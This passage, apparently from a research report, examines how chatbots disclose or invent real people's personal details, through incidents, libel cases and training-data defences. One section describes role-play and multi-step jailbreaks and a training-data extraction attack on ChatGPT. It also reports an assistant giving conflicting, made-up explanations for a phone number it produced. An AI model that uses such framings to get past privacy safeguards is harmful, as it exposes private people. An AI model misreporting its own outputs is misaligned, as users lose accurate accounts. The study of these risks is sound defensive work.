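Suppose 60 of 20,000 invented characters match a real person on surname, town and occupation, and 45 still match after the swap. The excess is 15, or 0.075 per cent of all characters. The standard error of this difference is about √(60 + 45), or 10, so an excess of 15 could easily be due to chance. With ten times as many characters and the same rates, the excess would be 150 with a standard error of about 32, which would be hard to explain by chance.

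The swap would show how many matches depend on a link between the details, but researchers should report the chance matches too, because they can also harm people. The study would have to be large. If one answer in 10,000 contained a memorised person, researchers would need about 30,000 answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, and a million to see about 100.

People would probably have to review the uncertain cases, which creates its own privacy problem. The reviewers would look up private individuals who never agreed to take part, sometimes to check whether an invented illness or crime resembles a real one. The researchers could limit the harm by publishing only totals and deleting the names once they had classified each match.

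## What do reported incidents show?

Nobody has counted the real people who appear in invented text, so the main evidence from everyday use is a small set of incidents. Most began with a request for facts, such as a company's phone number or information about a named person. Few began with a request for sample text or casual conversation, which is closer to asking a model to make something up. This doesn't mean fiction is safer, because real details in fiction are less likely to be discovered. Someone who gets a shop's number from a chatbot will probably call it, and whoever answers can ask where it came from, but a reader has little reason to call a fictional character's number.

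### Sample text and conversation

The closest case to a request for fiction dates from 2021, days after the code-sharing site GitHub announced Copilot, a tool that uses a language model to complete programs. A web developer had Copilot generate an "About Me" page for a person who didn't exist. The Verge reported that the page included a link to the GitHub profile of David Celis, a real programmer. Celis told The Verge that he wasn't surprised to find his public code in the training data.

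Memorisation is the most likely explanation, because Celis had popular public projects and had once worked at GitHub, so his profile link may have appeared in many files. Chance is hard to rule out, because the link ended in his first name and surname, and a plausible username often belongs to somebody on a site with tens of millions of accounts. Copilot also reads the file the programmer is editing, which could in principle have contained the link.

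The rest of the quoted text was bland, with a line about loving to learn and build things, so the page combined a real person's link with a generic description. Celis was amused to see his name but more concerned about copyright, since his licence requires credit for works derived from his code. GitHub held that training on public code is fair use under US copyright law, but that doesn't settle whether a sample page should point to a real person.

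Lee Luda, a Korean chatbot also called Iruda, exposed people's private details in conversation. The startup Scatter Lab gave it the character of a 20-year-old student, and it attracted more than 750,000 users within a month. *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* (Kim, 2021) reports that the chatbot's answers contained names, addresses and bank account numbers. These belonged to users of another Scatter Lab product, a dating advice app that analyzed private chats people submitted.

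The first evidence came from users. In *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues (Comprehensive)*, Bu describes reports of real names and detailed addresses. Some users also said that when they mentioned an ex-partner's pet name for them, the chatbot answered in a similar tone. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot built on couples' messages would sound like many people's ex-partners. Scatter Lab replied that it had removed names, phone numbers and addresses from the data.

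South Korea's privacy regulator, however, found that the company had trained its model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users without deleting or encrypting such details, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. The company had also put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database from which the chatbot selected its replies.

Lee Luda replied by picking a message that a real woman had once written to somebody else and sending it again, whereas GPT-2 and ChatGPT compose their answers word by word. A stranger could receive someone's address even if the model had memorised nothing, and the remedy would have been to clean the database. The case is poor evidence about memorisation, but it shows how an invented character can speak in real people's words. Some of those people may never have used the app, since Scatter Lab did not get consent from the other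 person in each chat.

In April 2021 the regulator imposed fines and penalties of 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations. The violations listed in Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* concern consent, children's data, the retention of old accounts and similar matters. One involves first names and locations in sample messages that the company had posted on GitHub. None concerns a particular reply from the chatbot, so the decision explains how personal details could have appeared in replies but doesn't confirm any individual user's report.

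In a civil case that followed, a Seoul court in June 2025 rejected the company's arguments that it had sufficiently disguised the data and that the training counted as scientific research, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. Lee (2025) reports in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* that damages were set at 100,000 to 400,000 won per person and that Scatter Lab has appealed. At 400,000 won each, damages for 259 plaintiffs would exceed the regulator's whole penalty.

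### Private numbers given out as business numbers

In June 2025, a record shop worker in the United Kingdom asked Meta's WhatsApp assistant for the phone number of TransPennine Express, a train company. Belanger (2025), in *Meta AI says man's number is a company helpline*, reports that the assistant gave him a private individual's number instead. When he asked where the number had come from, the assistant gave conflicting explanations. Those explanations don't help trace the source, because the model generated them the same way it generated the number.

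Meta said that it doesn't train the assistant on the numbers people use to register for WhatsApp. It added that this number was publicly available online and began with the same five digits as the train company's. Because the number was online, the model could have reproduced it from training data. The shared digits suggest that it could also have been a chance match. UK mobile numbers have 11 digits, so a model that reproduced the first five and generated the other six at random would produce one of a million possible numbers, many of which belong to somebody.

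But most private mobile numbers are not on the web. Suppose 1 per cent of the numbers in that block are. A random guess would then hit a published number once in 100 tries, while a number copied from a web page would always be a published one. Meta offered the number's presence on the web as reassurance, but it makes it more likely that the number came from training data or a web search. Whether that outweighs the evidence of the shared digits depends on how often the assistant guesses and how often it copies, which outsiders can't see.

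The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach*, an entry in a public incident monitor, treats the case as a disclosure of personal data. An AI system wrote the entry's summary. The word "Leaks" in the title suggests that the assistant had the man's number on file, which nobody has established.

Meta's chatbot had previously kept giving out a Business Insider reporter's phone number, according to Futurism. Strangers added him to a WhatsApp group and began asking him questions in Spanish. A screenshot showed that they had saved his number as "Meta AI". It remained unclear why the chatbot gave out his number. In March 2026, Google's Gemini gave out an Israeli engineer's number as the contact for a payment company.

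*El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a 39-year-old Spanish engineer who received at least eight calls or messages meant for businesses between August and October 2026. An angry customer seeking a refund from an online pharmacy sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash gave the engineer's number as the pharmacy's. Others wanted a used mountain bike, a car wash, or news of an order of mangoes. A Russian cook looking for work had got the number from ChatGPT. In the other cases where the engineer could confirm the source, it was mostly Gemini Flash.

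Numbers invented evenly at random would hardly ever produce this pattern. Spain has 100 million possible mobile numbers that start with 6. Suppose that chatbots invented 10 million of them in those three months, and that users contacted every one. Each number would come up 0.1 times on average, and the Poisson formula gives the expected count of numbers that come up eight times:

100,000,000 × 0.1⁸ × e^(−0.1) / 8! ≈ 0.00002

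The chance of this happening to anybody in Spain would be about one in 45,000, but that result depends heavily on all eight contacts having come from chatbots. If only four did, the same calculation gives about 380 such people. Both figures assume 10 million invented numbers, which is a deliberately high guess. With 1 million, the expected number of people with four contacts falls to 0.04.

So something probably made this number more likely than others. *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* (Elia, 2026) reports two expert explanations. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, finds it plausible that the assistants retrieve numbers associated with businesses on web pages. The engineer has had the number only since 2021 and suspects that it once belonged to a company. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, suggests that a model could generate the number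 without any such record, because models don't spread their errors evenly. The number would then be like the name "Elias", which current models give to character after character.

One former owner of the engineer's number would not explain its link to a pharmacy, a bike shop and a restaurant, but a web designer's use of it as a placeholder on many clients' sites might. A fairly simple test could separate the two explanations by switching off web search and asking for the numbers of businesses that don't exist. If the engineer's number still came up often, listings for those businesses could not be responsible. The next step would be to check whether the number appears in the training data, perhaps on a page of sample listings.

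The people who contacted him also lost some privacy. One woman, thinking she had reached a clinic, sent him her name, her photograph and a question about an intimate medical treatment. The same could happen if a company put an invented phone number on a sample form and a customer used it.

### When a web page supplies the detail

Many assistants can now search the web while answering. The software runs a search and adds text from the resulting pages to the context, which the model uses to write its answer. A phone number can therefore reach the user even if it was never in the training data.

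Fraudsters have taken advantage of this. Slashdot's *Google's 'AI Overview' Pointed Him to a Customer Service Number* recounts how a man looking for a cruise company's helpline got a scammer's number from Google's AI-written summary. A Washington Post reporter found the same number in Google and ChatGPT answers, listed as the helpline of other cruise companies. OpenAI said that many of the pages ChatGPT had cited appeared to be gone, and that ChatGPT's information could take time to update. AI answers can therefore link one number to several businesses because web pages do, which gives some support to Petrini's explanation of the Spanish case.

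Search also makes it much easier to find someone deliberately. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) cites a test in which Futurism asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, for the addresses of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok gave correct, current home addresses for at least ten. Sherman's concern is data brokers, companies that compile and sell personal details. Unlike the other incidents, this test has a known number of attempts, but its 30 per cent rate is for people looked up by name and can't be applied to stories in which the user names nobody.

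An assistant usually has no reason to search when asked for a story, but it might have one when asked for a realistic case study set in a particular town. If it read local news first, it would have a real person's history in its context when it began to invent details.

### False stories about real people

In August 2024, Microsoft's Bing Copilot falsely described Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who covers court cases, as a confessed child abuser, a con man who defrauded widows, and an escapee from a psychiatric institution. It also gave his phone number and home address. The crimes came from cases he had reported on. Magnussen and Böhme describe Copilot's response in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*.

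This is a severe case of recombination. Bernklau's name had often appeared in print beside those crimes, always as the reporter, and the model presented him as the accused. Bing Copilot could search the web, so it may have had his articles in its context, or it may have learned the association in training. The published account doesn't show which. Microsoft responded by blocking his name, which also stopped the chatbot from mentioning his journalism. Magnussen and Böhme point out that he could lose readers and work as a result.

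Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who was not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. This was false, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority, asking it to order OpenAI to delete the false output, adjust the model and pay a fine. By then ChatGPT had begun searching the web for information about people and no longer called him a murderer, but noyb objected that the model might still contain the false information.

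The correct details made ChatGPT's answer more frightening for Holmen, but they don't show where it came from, because they could have been lucky guesses. If 15 per cent of fathers have three children, about one in 50 has three sons. If 4 per cent of the population live in his home town, a guess of three sons and that town would be right for about one father in 1,300. That is unlikely for any one man, but a great many people have typed their own names into ChatGPT. Among 100,000 fathers who got such a lurid story, about 75 would find both details correct by luck, and those who found nothing true in it would have less reason to complain.

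### The duty to be accurate

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. People also have the right to have false data about them corrected and, in some circumstances, to have their data erased. Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person, so it can include a false claim that someone was convicted of murder.

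These rights suit a database, where someone can find the wrong entry and change it, but a language model has no entry for Holmen to correct. Blocking a name, as Microsoft did with Bernklau's, hides the error without correcting it and also hides all true information about the person. Magnussen and Böhme reviewed several widely cited surveys of privacy in language models and found that none mentioned the accuracy of personal data. The surveys concentrated on leaks and attacks.

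They suggest judging a model by whether it alters the information it was given, since it can't correct an error without the correct information. By that standard, the model failed in Bernklau's case, because his articles contained no accusations against him. If an old directory lists the Spanish engineer's number as a shop's, a model that repeats the listing has altered nothing, but the number is still not the shop's and the engineer gets the same calls.

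Stout (2026), in *LLMs Are Not Databases*, objects to treating fabricated statements as privacy violations. If a model writes that John Doe is a lawyer in Chicago, it may have just combined a common name, a common profession and a large city. Stout argues that penalising this as a disclosure of personal data would be out of proportion to the harm, especially if the model never processed the supposed facts in training. The argument concerns US law, where liability generally depends on disclosure or misuse. It is persuasive for John Doe but much less so for Holmen, who was harmed by the false part of the answer.

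It is less clear how the accuracy duty applies to requested fiction. Under the GDPR, accuracy depends on the purpose of the processing, and people don't write stories to state facts. The regulation also requires member states to make exceptions for literary expression where these are necessary for free speech. However, a generated case study may circulate without being labeled as invented. If a made-up notary matches a real one only by chance, it is also debatable whether the story relates to the real notary.

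### A fictional namesake in court

An English court faced that last question in a libel case over a 1908 newspaper article. The *Sunday Chronicle* had printed a humorous sketch about a churchwarden from Peckham, named Artemus Jones, who was enjoying himself in France with a woman who was not his wife. A barrister named Thomas Artemus Jones sued. He was not a churchwarden and didn't live in Peckham, but friends testified that they had taken the article to be about him. The jury awarded him £1,750.

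The House of Lords upheld the award in *Hulton v Jones*, reported in 1910. The newspaper argued that it had meant the character to be imaginary, but the judges held that its intention was no defence if reasonable readers would think the words referred to the claimant. The name was so unusual that two wrong details had not stopped readers from making that connection.

Jones had also written for the same newspaper some years earlier. Someone there may have half-remembered his name, or it may have been a coincidence, but the damage to him was the same once his friends had read the article. The court accepted that nobody had intended to refer to him, and it did not need to know where the name came from.

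Despite the decision, a novelist who accidentally defames a real person is not always liable today. Later British legislation gave publishers a way to make amends for unintentional libel, and the Defamation Act 2013, in force since January 2014, requires claimants in England and Wales to show serious harm. American law generally requires some fault. Libel also requires that someone other than the claimant read the words, so an answer that only Holmen saw would not be enough, but a case study that a lecturer hands out to 200 students would meet this requirement.

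### What the cases leave open

Reported incidents show that this can happen, but not how often. Nobody knows how many "About Me" pages Copilot generated in 2021 without naming a real person, or how many people have appeared in generated stories and never found out. Magnussen and Böhme searched three incident databases, noyb's complaints and the research literature for inaccurate statements about people, and found very few documented cases. They note that such databases tend to file these cases under misleading information instead of privacy. The OECD monitor, however, filed the WhatsApp case under privacy, so counting only one category would miss some cases.

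Stout cites a rate of about 0.1 per cent for verbatim extraction from GPT-2, but this is a minimum. It comes from dividing 604 confirmed passages by 600,000 generated samples, of which Carlini and colleagues checked only 1,800. About a third of the checked samples were memorised, but that doesn't give a reliable general rate either, because the researchers had picked the samples most likely to be memorised.

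The source of the detail is often as uncertain as the frequency. The table gives the explanations that remain possible on the published evidence.

| Case | Training data | Text supplied at the time | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot's sample page | Likely | Possible, from the open file | Possible |
| Lee Luda | Not needed | Established, from stored messages | Very unlikely |
| WhatsApp and the train company | Possible | Possible, from a web page | Possible |
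| Spanish engineer | Possible | Possible, from a web page | Only if models favour the number |
| Martin Bernklau | Possible | Possible, from his articles | Very unlikely |
| Arve Hjalmar Holmen | Possible | Possible, if ChatGPT searched | Possible for the true details |

Lee Luda is the only case in which it has been established how the private details reached the chatbot's output, and that took a regulator's investigation. In the other cases, the developer could probably use its own records to find out whether the assistant ran a search, which pages it read, and whether the number or name occurs in the training data. An outsider with only a screenshot cannot see those records. Asking the chatbot again is unreliable, because sampling may give a different answer and the developer may have changed the model or blocked the name since the complaint.

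## Does calling it fiction help someone extract personal data?

In most of the reported incidents, nobody was trying to find a stranger's private details. Some people do try, sometimes by presenting the request as a story, a role or a hypothetical case. This can get a chat model to answer when it would otherwise refuse. But the answer may be invented, and in the best-documented test, most were wrong.

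### Why a story can get past a refusal

Chat training teaches a model to decline what look like requests for private information, but a request for a scene in a novel looks more like a creative task. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) explain in *Guarding the Guardrails* that a fictional frame makes a harmful request appear legitimate and creative.

Calling a request fiction doesn't change what the model has memorised, so it can't extract a detail the model never learned. It also makes invented details an acceptable response, so the wording that weakens a refusal can also make the answer less reliable.

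Base models aren't trained to refuse requests, so an attacker doesn't need to call the request fiction. Makhlouf and colleagues gave GPT-J-6B 5,000 prompts that had the layout of an email but no text from a real one. On average, the output contained 374 different real addresses from the Enron emails, compared with 413 for prompts that quoted real training emails. Repetition in the training data made a much bigger difference. Across all seven models they tested, they recovered 27 per cent of the addresses that occurred at least 50 times and 0.2 per cent of those that occurred once.

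### Role-play and ChatGPT in 2023

In *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) compared direct requests with role-play. They collected names from the Enron emails and from university web pages, then asked ChatGPT for each person's email address or phone number. An extended version of the role-play also encouraged the model to guess. The researchers checked every answer against the contact details they had collected.

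The table shows how many details were right, out of the number that ChatGPT produced.

| Details requested | Direct request | Role-play | Extended role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 addresses at Enron | 0 of 0 | 26 of 46 | 37 of 85 |
| 100 other addresses in the Enron emails | 0 of 1 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 97 |
| 50 university addresses | 0 of 1 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 48 |
| 300 phone numbers in the Enron emails | 0 of 0 | 0 of 77 | 0 of 101 |
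| 50 university phone numbers | 0 of 0 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 20 |

Role-play clearly weakened the refusals. Direct requests for 588 details produced two answers, while the extended role-play produced 351. But only 39 of the 351 were right, and 37 of those were addresses at Enron. For university staff, the extended role-play produced 38 more addresses than the simpler one, but no more correct ones.

Even the 37 Enron addresses may not have been memorised, since Li and colleagues acknowledge that most followed a common pattern that a model could guess. The 88 Enron addresses were also common in the emails, while the 100 others were rare, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effect of repetition from that of a predictable pattern. ChatGPT did reproduce one long Enron email word for word, which suggests that the emails were in its training data.

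Taking the most frequent of five answers also raised the number of correct Enron addresses from 37 to 52. Even without role-play, direct requests produced the right address at least once in five attempts for about 8 per cent of the Enron employees, so the refusals were not fully reliable.

Someone looking for a professor's published email address had little reason to disguise the request as fiction once chat models could search the web. Microsoft's New Bing, which combined a chat model with a search engine, gave 47 of the 50 university email addresses and 24 of the 50 phone numbers when asked directly. Li and colleagues think the search engine was mainly responsible.

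### What is known about newer models

No published study appears to have repeated this comparison on current chat models and checked whether each detail was real. Nakka, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyEvalClaw*, note that relatively few studies have tested how jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, affect privacy. They collected 125,000 answers from five models, using 55 jailbreak strategies and the names of 50 people from the Enron emails. They mainly asked whether automated judges could recognise a disclosure, rather than which strategy worked best.

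The judges often disagreed, including about fictional narratives. On 350 answers labelled by humans, the majority verdict of 12 safety classifiers matched the human label only 51 per cent of the time, while the best language model used as a judge matched it 80 per cent of the time.

People classed 218 of the 350 answers, or 62 per cent, as disclosures, but the share that revealed a true detail could be far lower. The researchers believe that the details they asked for were not in the Enron emails. The models might have learned some of them elsewhere, but they probably invented many.

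Asking a model whether it recognises the person doesn't solve this problem. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14 to 20 per cent of invented names. Some of those names may belong to real people by chance, but a model's claim to recognise someone is still weak evidence that a detail about them is true.

A broader test suggests that role-play still weakens some models' safeguards. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models 264 requests covering 11 hazards, including privacy, then repeated the requests using known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent, and role-play was among the most effective techniques.

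The effect varied widely between models. For the three with 31 billion weights or fewer, the share of unsafe answers rose by about 21 percentage points. If all eight models count equally in the average, the five larger ones must have shown almost no change overall. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. The researchers offer several possible reasons, including genuine resistance, failure to understand the altered request, and errors by the automated judges.

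These figures combine all 11 hazards, and the largest increases were for violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons. The benchmark also scores whether an answer legitimises or enables harm, so an invented home address could count as unsafe even if nobody lives there.

### An attack that used no fiction

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, extracted training text from ChatGPT without asking for a story or assigning it a role. An unusual instruction made the model abandon its chat style and continue text much as a base model does. The researchers extracted more than 10,000 different passages for about $200.

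They examined 15,000 of the model's outputs for personal details and searched for those details in nine terabytes of web text. Memorised personal details appeared in 16.9 per cent of the outputs. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal details, 85.8 per cent contained real ones. In Li and colleagues' extended role-play, only 11 per cent of the details were real. One likely reason for the difference is that Li and colleagues asked for specific facts that the model often hadn't memorised, whereas here it could produce any text it had memorised.

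The 16.9 per cent includes web addresses, social media handles and names with birthdays. It amounts to about 2,500 outputs, though the researchers describe the people affected as "dozens of individuals". Some matches could be coincidences, because nine terabytes of web text will contain almost any common name. But the automated search also missed memorised text. When the researchers checked 494 outputs by hand, they found 150 online, while the search had found only 70.

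Another experiment shows how well chat training can hide memorised text. The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted and gave ChatGPT all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed 3.5 per cent of them correctly. A related OpenAI model that follows instructions but isn't trained for conversation completed 75 per cent. An ordinary test would therefore have missed most of the text ChatGPT was known to have memorised.

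Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the attack on 30 August 2023 and allowed 90 days for a fix before publishing. They don't say what OpenAI changed. If the company only blocked the instruction, the memorised text would still have been in the model. The attack did not work on any other commercial model they tested.

### From attack to accident

A successful extraction shows that a model holds a detail, provided that a lucky guess can be ruled out. It doesn't show how often the detail will appear in answers to innocent requests. An attacker looks for the prompt that works best, but the accidental rate depends on everything that ordinary users type:

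accidental rate = sum over all ordinary requests of (how common the request is × probability that the answer contains the detail)

Suppose the best attack produces someone's phone number in 40 per cent of answers. If one ordinary request in 100,000 works equally well and the rest never produce the number, it will appear in four of every million answers to ordinary requests. If one in 1,000 works equally well, it will appear in 400 per million. The attack's success rate is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to work out how often ordinary requests reveal the number.

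Li and colleagues' ChatGPT results are especially hard to apply to accidental disclosures because every request for an email address or phone number named a real person. A novelist who asks for an invented engineer doesn't name a real person, but also gives ChatGPT no reason to refuse.

A failed attack is also limited reassurance, because different prompts extract different text. Nasr and colleagues compared two ways of extracting text from GPT-J-6B. In the first, whose results came from earlier research, the model completed 5,010 training passages when given their true openings. In the second, they prompted the model with short snippets of Wikipedia and generated several hundred billion tokens. This recovered only 1,799 of those 5,010 passages, but also 618 that the first method had missed.

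Luo and colleagues found that none of the 2,214 real contact details mGPT3-13B produced when asked for lists had turned up in their extraction tests, which had the model complete training text or supply details for a named person. The extraction tests covered only part of the training data, so a small overlap was to be expected. But a developer who removed every detail found in those tests would have left all 2,214 in place.

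Barmina and colleagues found that some base models copy more long passages with no prompt than under a prefix attack, so the amount a model copies under attack isn't an upper limit on how much it may copy by accident.

### Why judging intent settles little

A novelist and a stalker could use the same words to ask for a scene in which a detective reads out a witness's home address. The stalker could also spread the request over several harmless-looking messages, a tactic that Giarrusso and colleagues describe as particularly hard to detect.

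Even a good filter for intent would block mostly innocent users. If 100 of a million requests for fiction came from attackers, a filter that catches 90 per cent of attackers and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of everyone else would stop 90 attackers and 9,999 innocent users. It would also not protect people whose details appear by accident in the answers to the 989,901 innocent requests it let through.

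Training a model to recognise the style of known attacks has a similar drawback. Maple and colleagues point out that such a model may reject a harmless prompt because it looks like a jailbreak. The training could therefore improve the model's score on a test of attacks while making it less useful to someone who really is writing a novel.

A check on the output doesn't depend on what the user intended. If a fictional detective reads out a real person's address, that person needs protection whether or not the user wanted the address. The check can therefore catch both deliberate extraction and accidental disclosure, but a classifier usually can't tell from the text alone whether an address is real or invented.

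## What can be done to the training data and the training process?

Developers can change the text a model learns from or the way it learns before anyone makes a request, so they don't have to guess what the user intends. To prevent accidental disclosure, these measures must work even when the request is innocent and names nobody. A nursing lecturer who asks for an invented medical error doesn't mention the real nurse, so a protection triggered only by the nurse's name won't help. No change to training can stop chance matches or copying from the context, because neither depends on memorised text.

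### Finding and removing personal details

The simplest filters use pattern matching. A developer specifies the format of a detail, such as an email address with its @ sign and ending, and software searches for every string that fits. Subramani and colleagues also wrote rules to reduce false alarms. For phone numbers, the rules check that the area code is valid and look for surrounding text that suggests the digits are a part number or an ISBN.

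False alarms remained common. Subramani and colleagues estimate that about 77 per cent of the strings their software flagged as email addresses in the Pile were genuine, but only 22 per cent of those flagged as ordinary US phone numbers. One false alarm was 2147483647, the largest whole number that many programs can store, which looks like a phone number because it has ten digits and begins with the Dallas area code, 214. Deleting every match would therefore damage a lot of code. The researchers checked only flagged strings, so nobody knows how many real details the software missed.

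Names have no fixed format, so pattern matching can't find them. Named-entity recognition uses a model trained on labelled examples to mark the words that refer to people, places and organisations. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) cites a detector that found 97 per cent of the names in medical notes and 80 per cent of the care unit numbers. Removing 97 per cent of the names from a dataset with a million would leave 30,000.

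Subramani and colleagues consider such models too slow for whole pretraining datasets, but newer ones are faster. OpenAI's Privacy Filter labels a text in a single pass, using only 50 million of its 1.5 billion weights for each token. It looks for eight kinds of detail: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, warn that it can miss uncommon names, regional naming conventions, initials and specialised identifiers, and that it doesn't guarantee anonymity. The filter is therefore more likely to miss people with uncommon names, who are also the easiest to identify.

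Lukas and colleagues tested whether removing personal details from training text prevents leaks. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on cases from the European Court of Human Rights and generated about 4 million tokens from an empty prompt, which makes the test relevant to accidental disclosure. Without protection, the output contained 23 per cent of the personal details in the training text. When they first replaced every detected detail with a mask, they found none in the output. But they used the same detection step to remove details and to count leaks, so the count would also miss anything the detector overlooked.

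### Preprocessing and training defences compared

Even a perfect name detector would leave people's life events in the training data. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*. They generated 5,000 fictional patient records and added 100 more, each containing a made-up medicine name. Some of the added records appeared once and others up to 64 times. They then fine-tuned two open models on the records, using a different protection each time.

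To measure leakage, they gave each model the opening of an added record, up to the medicine, and compared the probability of the true name with those of 6,300 other made-up names. The table shows how often the true name was the most probable.

| Protection | Qwen3.5-4B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 73% |
| Identifiers removed by Privacy Filter | 87% | 68% |
| Goldfish | 53% | 37% |
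| Records rewritten by GPT-5.5 | 12% | 4% |
| The same, with distinctive details replaced | 5% | 1% |
| Differential privacy (ε = 8) | 0% | 0% |

Goldfish is a training method in which the model isn't trained to predict about a quarter of the tokens. It skips the same tokens in every identical copy of a passage, so the model doesn't learn them through repetition.

Removing identifiers made almost no difference, because a medicine name isn't an identifier. In one example, the filter removed the patient's name, address and social security number but left the sex, a miscarriage, heart surgery and a criminal record. It also left the date of birth, although it is meant to remove dates that identify a person. Lukas and colleagues cite an estimate that sex, birth date and postcode together identify between 63 and 87 per cent of the US population. The filter had removed the postcode, but someone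 who knew about the surgery could probably identify the patient without it.

Zhao and colleagues measured capability by how well the models predicted unseen medical records. The unprotected models did best, and differential privacy made predictions substantially worse. Models trained on text rewritten to replace distinctive details predicted nearly as well as the unprotected models and leaked far less, so the researchers consider rewriting the best balance between capability and privacy.

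The percentages show how firmly fine-tuning can fix a detail in a model, but they don't measure how often a request for an invented patient would bring out a memorised one, because the prompts quoted the added records. After two passes over the unprotected records, Qwen3.5-4B had a 16 per cent chance of completing a record with a medicine it had seen in only one record, while the chance for gpt-oss-20b was about one in 37,000.

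Rewriting can also fail when the same detail appears many times. GPT-5.5 rewrote each copy separately, and a detail stays in the training data if even one rewrite keeps it. If each rewrite had a 2 per cent chance of keeping the detail, the chance that at least one of 64 did so would be 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73 per cent. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in one group of records that each appeared 16 times. Qwen3.5-4B reproduced one medicine 0.5 per cent of the time, while the next most likely medicine in the group had a chance of about one in 100 billion.

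A hospital could afford to use a language model to rewrite its records before fine-tuning on them, but rewriting the trillions of tokens used in pretraining would cost far more.

### Substitutes that belong to someone else

Zhao and colleagues told the rewriting model to use realistic values instead of placeholders such as "[NAME]", but a realistic value may belong to a real person. In their published example, GPT-5.5 gave the fictional patient a new name, a street address in a real town and a new social security number. The original number began with 999, a range the US government never issues. The replacement came from a range it does issue, so it could be a real person's number.

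Substitute names have the same problem on a larger scale. In the earlier example, there was a 29 per cent chance that someone in a city of 340,000 had a given common name. If every substitute carried that chance, 5,000 rewritten records would contain more than 1,400 such matches, each linking a real resident's name to someone else's illnesses. A model might then memorise the substitute and reuse it in a story. The study measured whether the original secrets leaked, not whether the substitutes matched real people.

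Using the same substitute for a person throughout a dataset keeps the sentences consistent and makes them more useful for training. Lukas and colleagues point out that it also preserves the links between sentences about that person. A reader who recognises the person in one sentence can find them in all the others.

### Removing repeated text

Models reproduce repeated passages far more often than passages that appear only once in the training data, so developers can reduce memorisation by deleting the extra copies. Many web datasets exclude duplicate pages, but the same paragraph can still occur on thousands of different pages. To find these repeats, software lists every position in the dataset and sorts the positions by the text that follows them. This puts identical passages next to each other, so the software can delete all but one.

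Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, compared two models with 1.5 billion parameters. One was trained on an ordinary web dataset and the other on a version with exact repeats of 50 tokens or more removed. The researchers generated a million samples from each model without a prompt. The first model reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character passages from its training data, and the second reproduced 68,090, about a twentieth as many. Earlier research they cite found that deduplication did not make models worse at predicting text.

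This is good evidence that the method works when nobody is trying to extract anything. Its effect on personal details is less certain. Kandpal and colleagues found that models generated a passage with ten copies about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one, so cutting ten copies to one should make a very large difference. Lukas and colleagues found a weaker relation for personal details in fine-tuned models, where ten times as many copies led to about ten times as many leaks.

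The method also removes long passages rather than individual facts, so it misses contact details shorter than 50 tokens. It leaves reworded descriptions of a person in the data, and Wei and colleagues' models could still learn from such descriptions. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that finding near-duplicates and texts with the same meaning is an open problem.

Deduplication does not help with details that appear only once in the training data. Pretrained models seldom output such details, but Lukas and colleagues found that their unprotected fine-tuned models did output some of them.

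### Limiting the influence of each text

Differential privacy limits how much any one piece of training data can affect the finished model. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single unit, such as one document. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if this holds for every such pair and every set of possible outcomes O:

Pr(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ O) + δ

The outcome can be anything the model does after training, including writing a particular phone number in a story. When ε is small, the outcome is almost as likely without the document as with it. The term δ is a tiny allowance for cases that break the limit.

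Google's VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights, was trained with ε = 2 and δ = 0.00000000011. Suppose that, without a certain page in its training data, the model would have a one in a million chance of including a nurse's phone number in an answer. Adding the page can raise that chance to at most 7.4 in a million, because e² is about 7.4. At ε = 8, the value in Zhao and colleagues' main comparison, e⁸ is about 2,981, so the maximum is about 2,981 in a million, or 0.3 per cent. These are worst cases, and the real effect is often much smaller.

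Developers usually obtain the guarantee by clipping and adding noise. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, a list of adjustments to the weights that would make the example more probable. Private training shrinks every gradient that is longer than a fixed limit C. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 is divided by 5, while one of length 0.5 stays as it is. An unusual phone number therefore can't pull the model harder than other text. The software then combines the gradients in a batch:

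update = (sum of clipped gradients + random noise) / batch size

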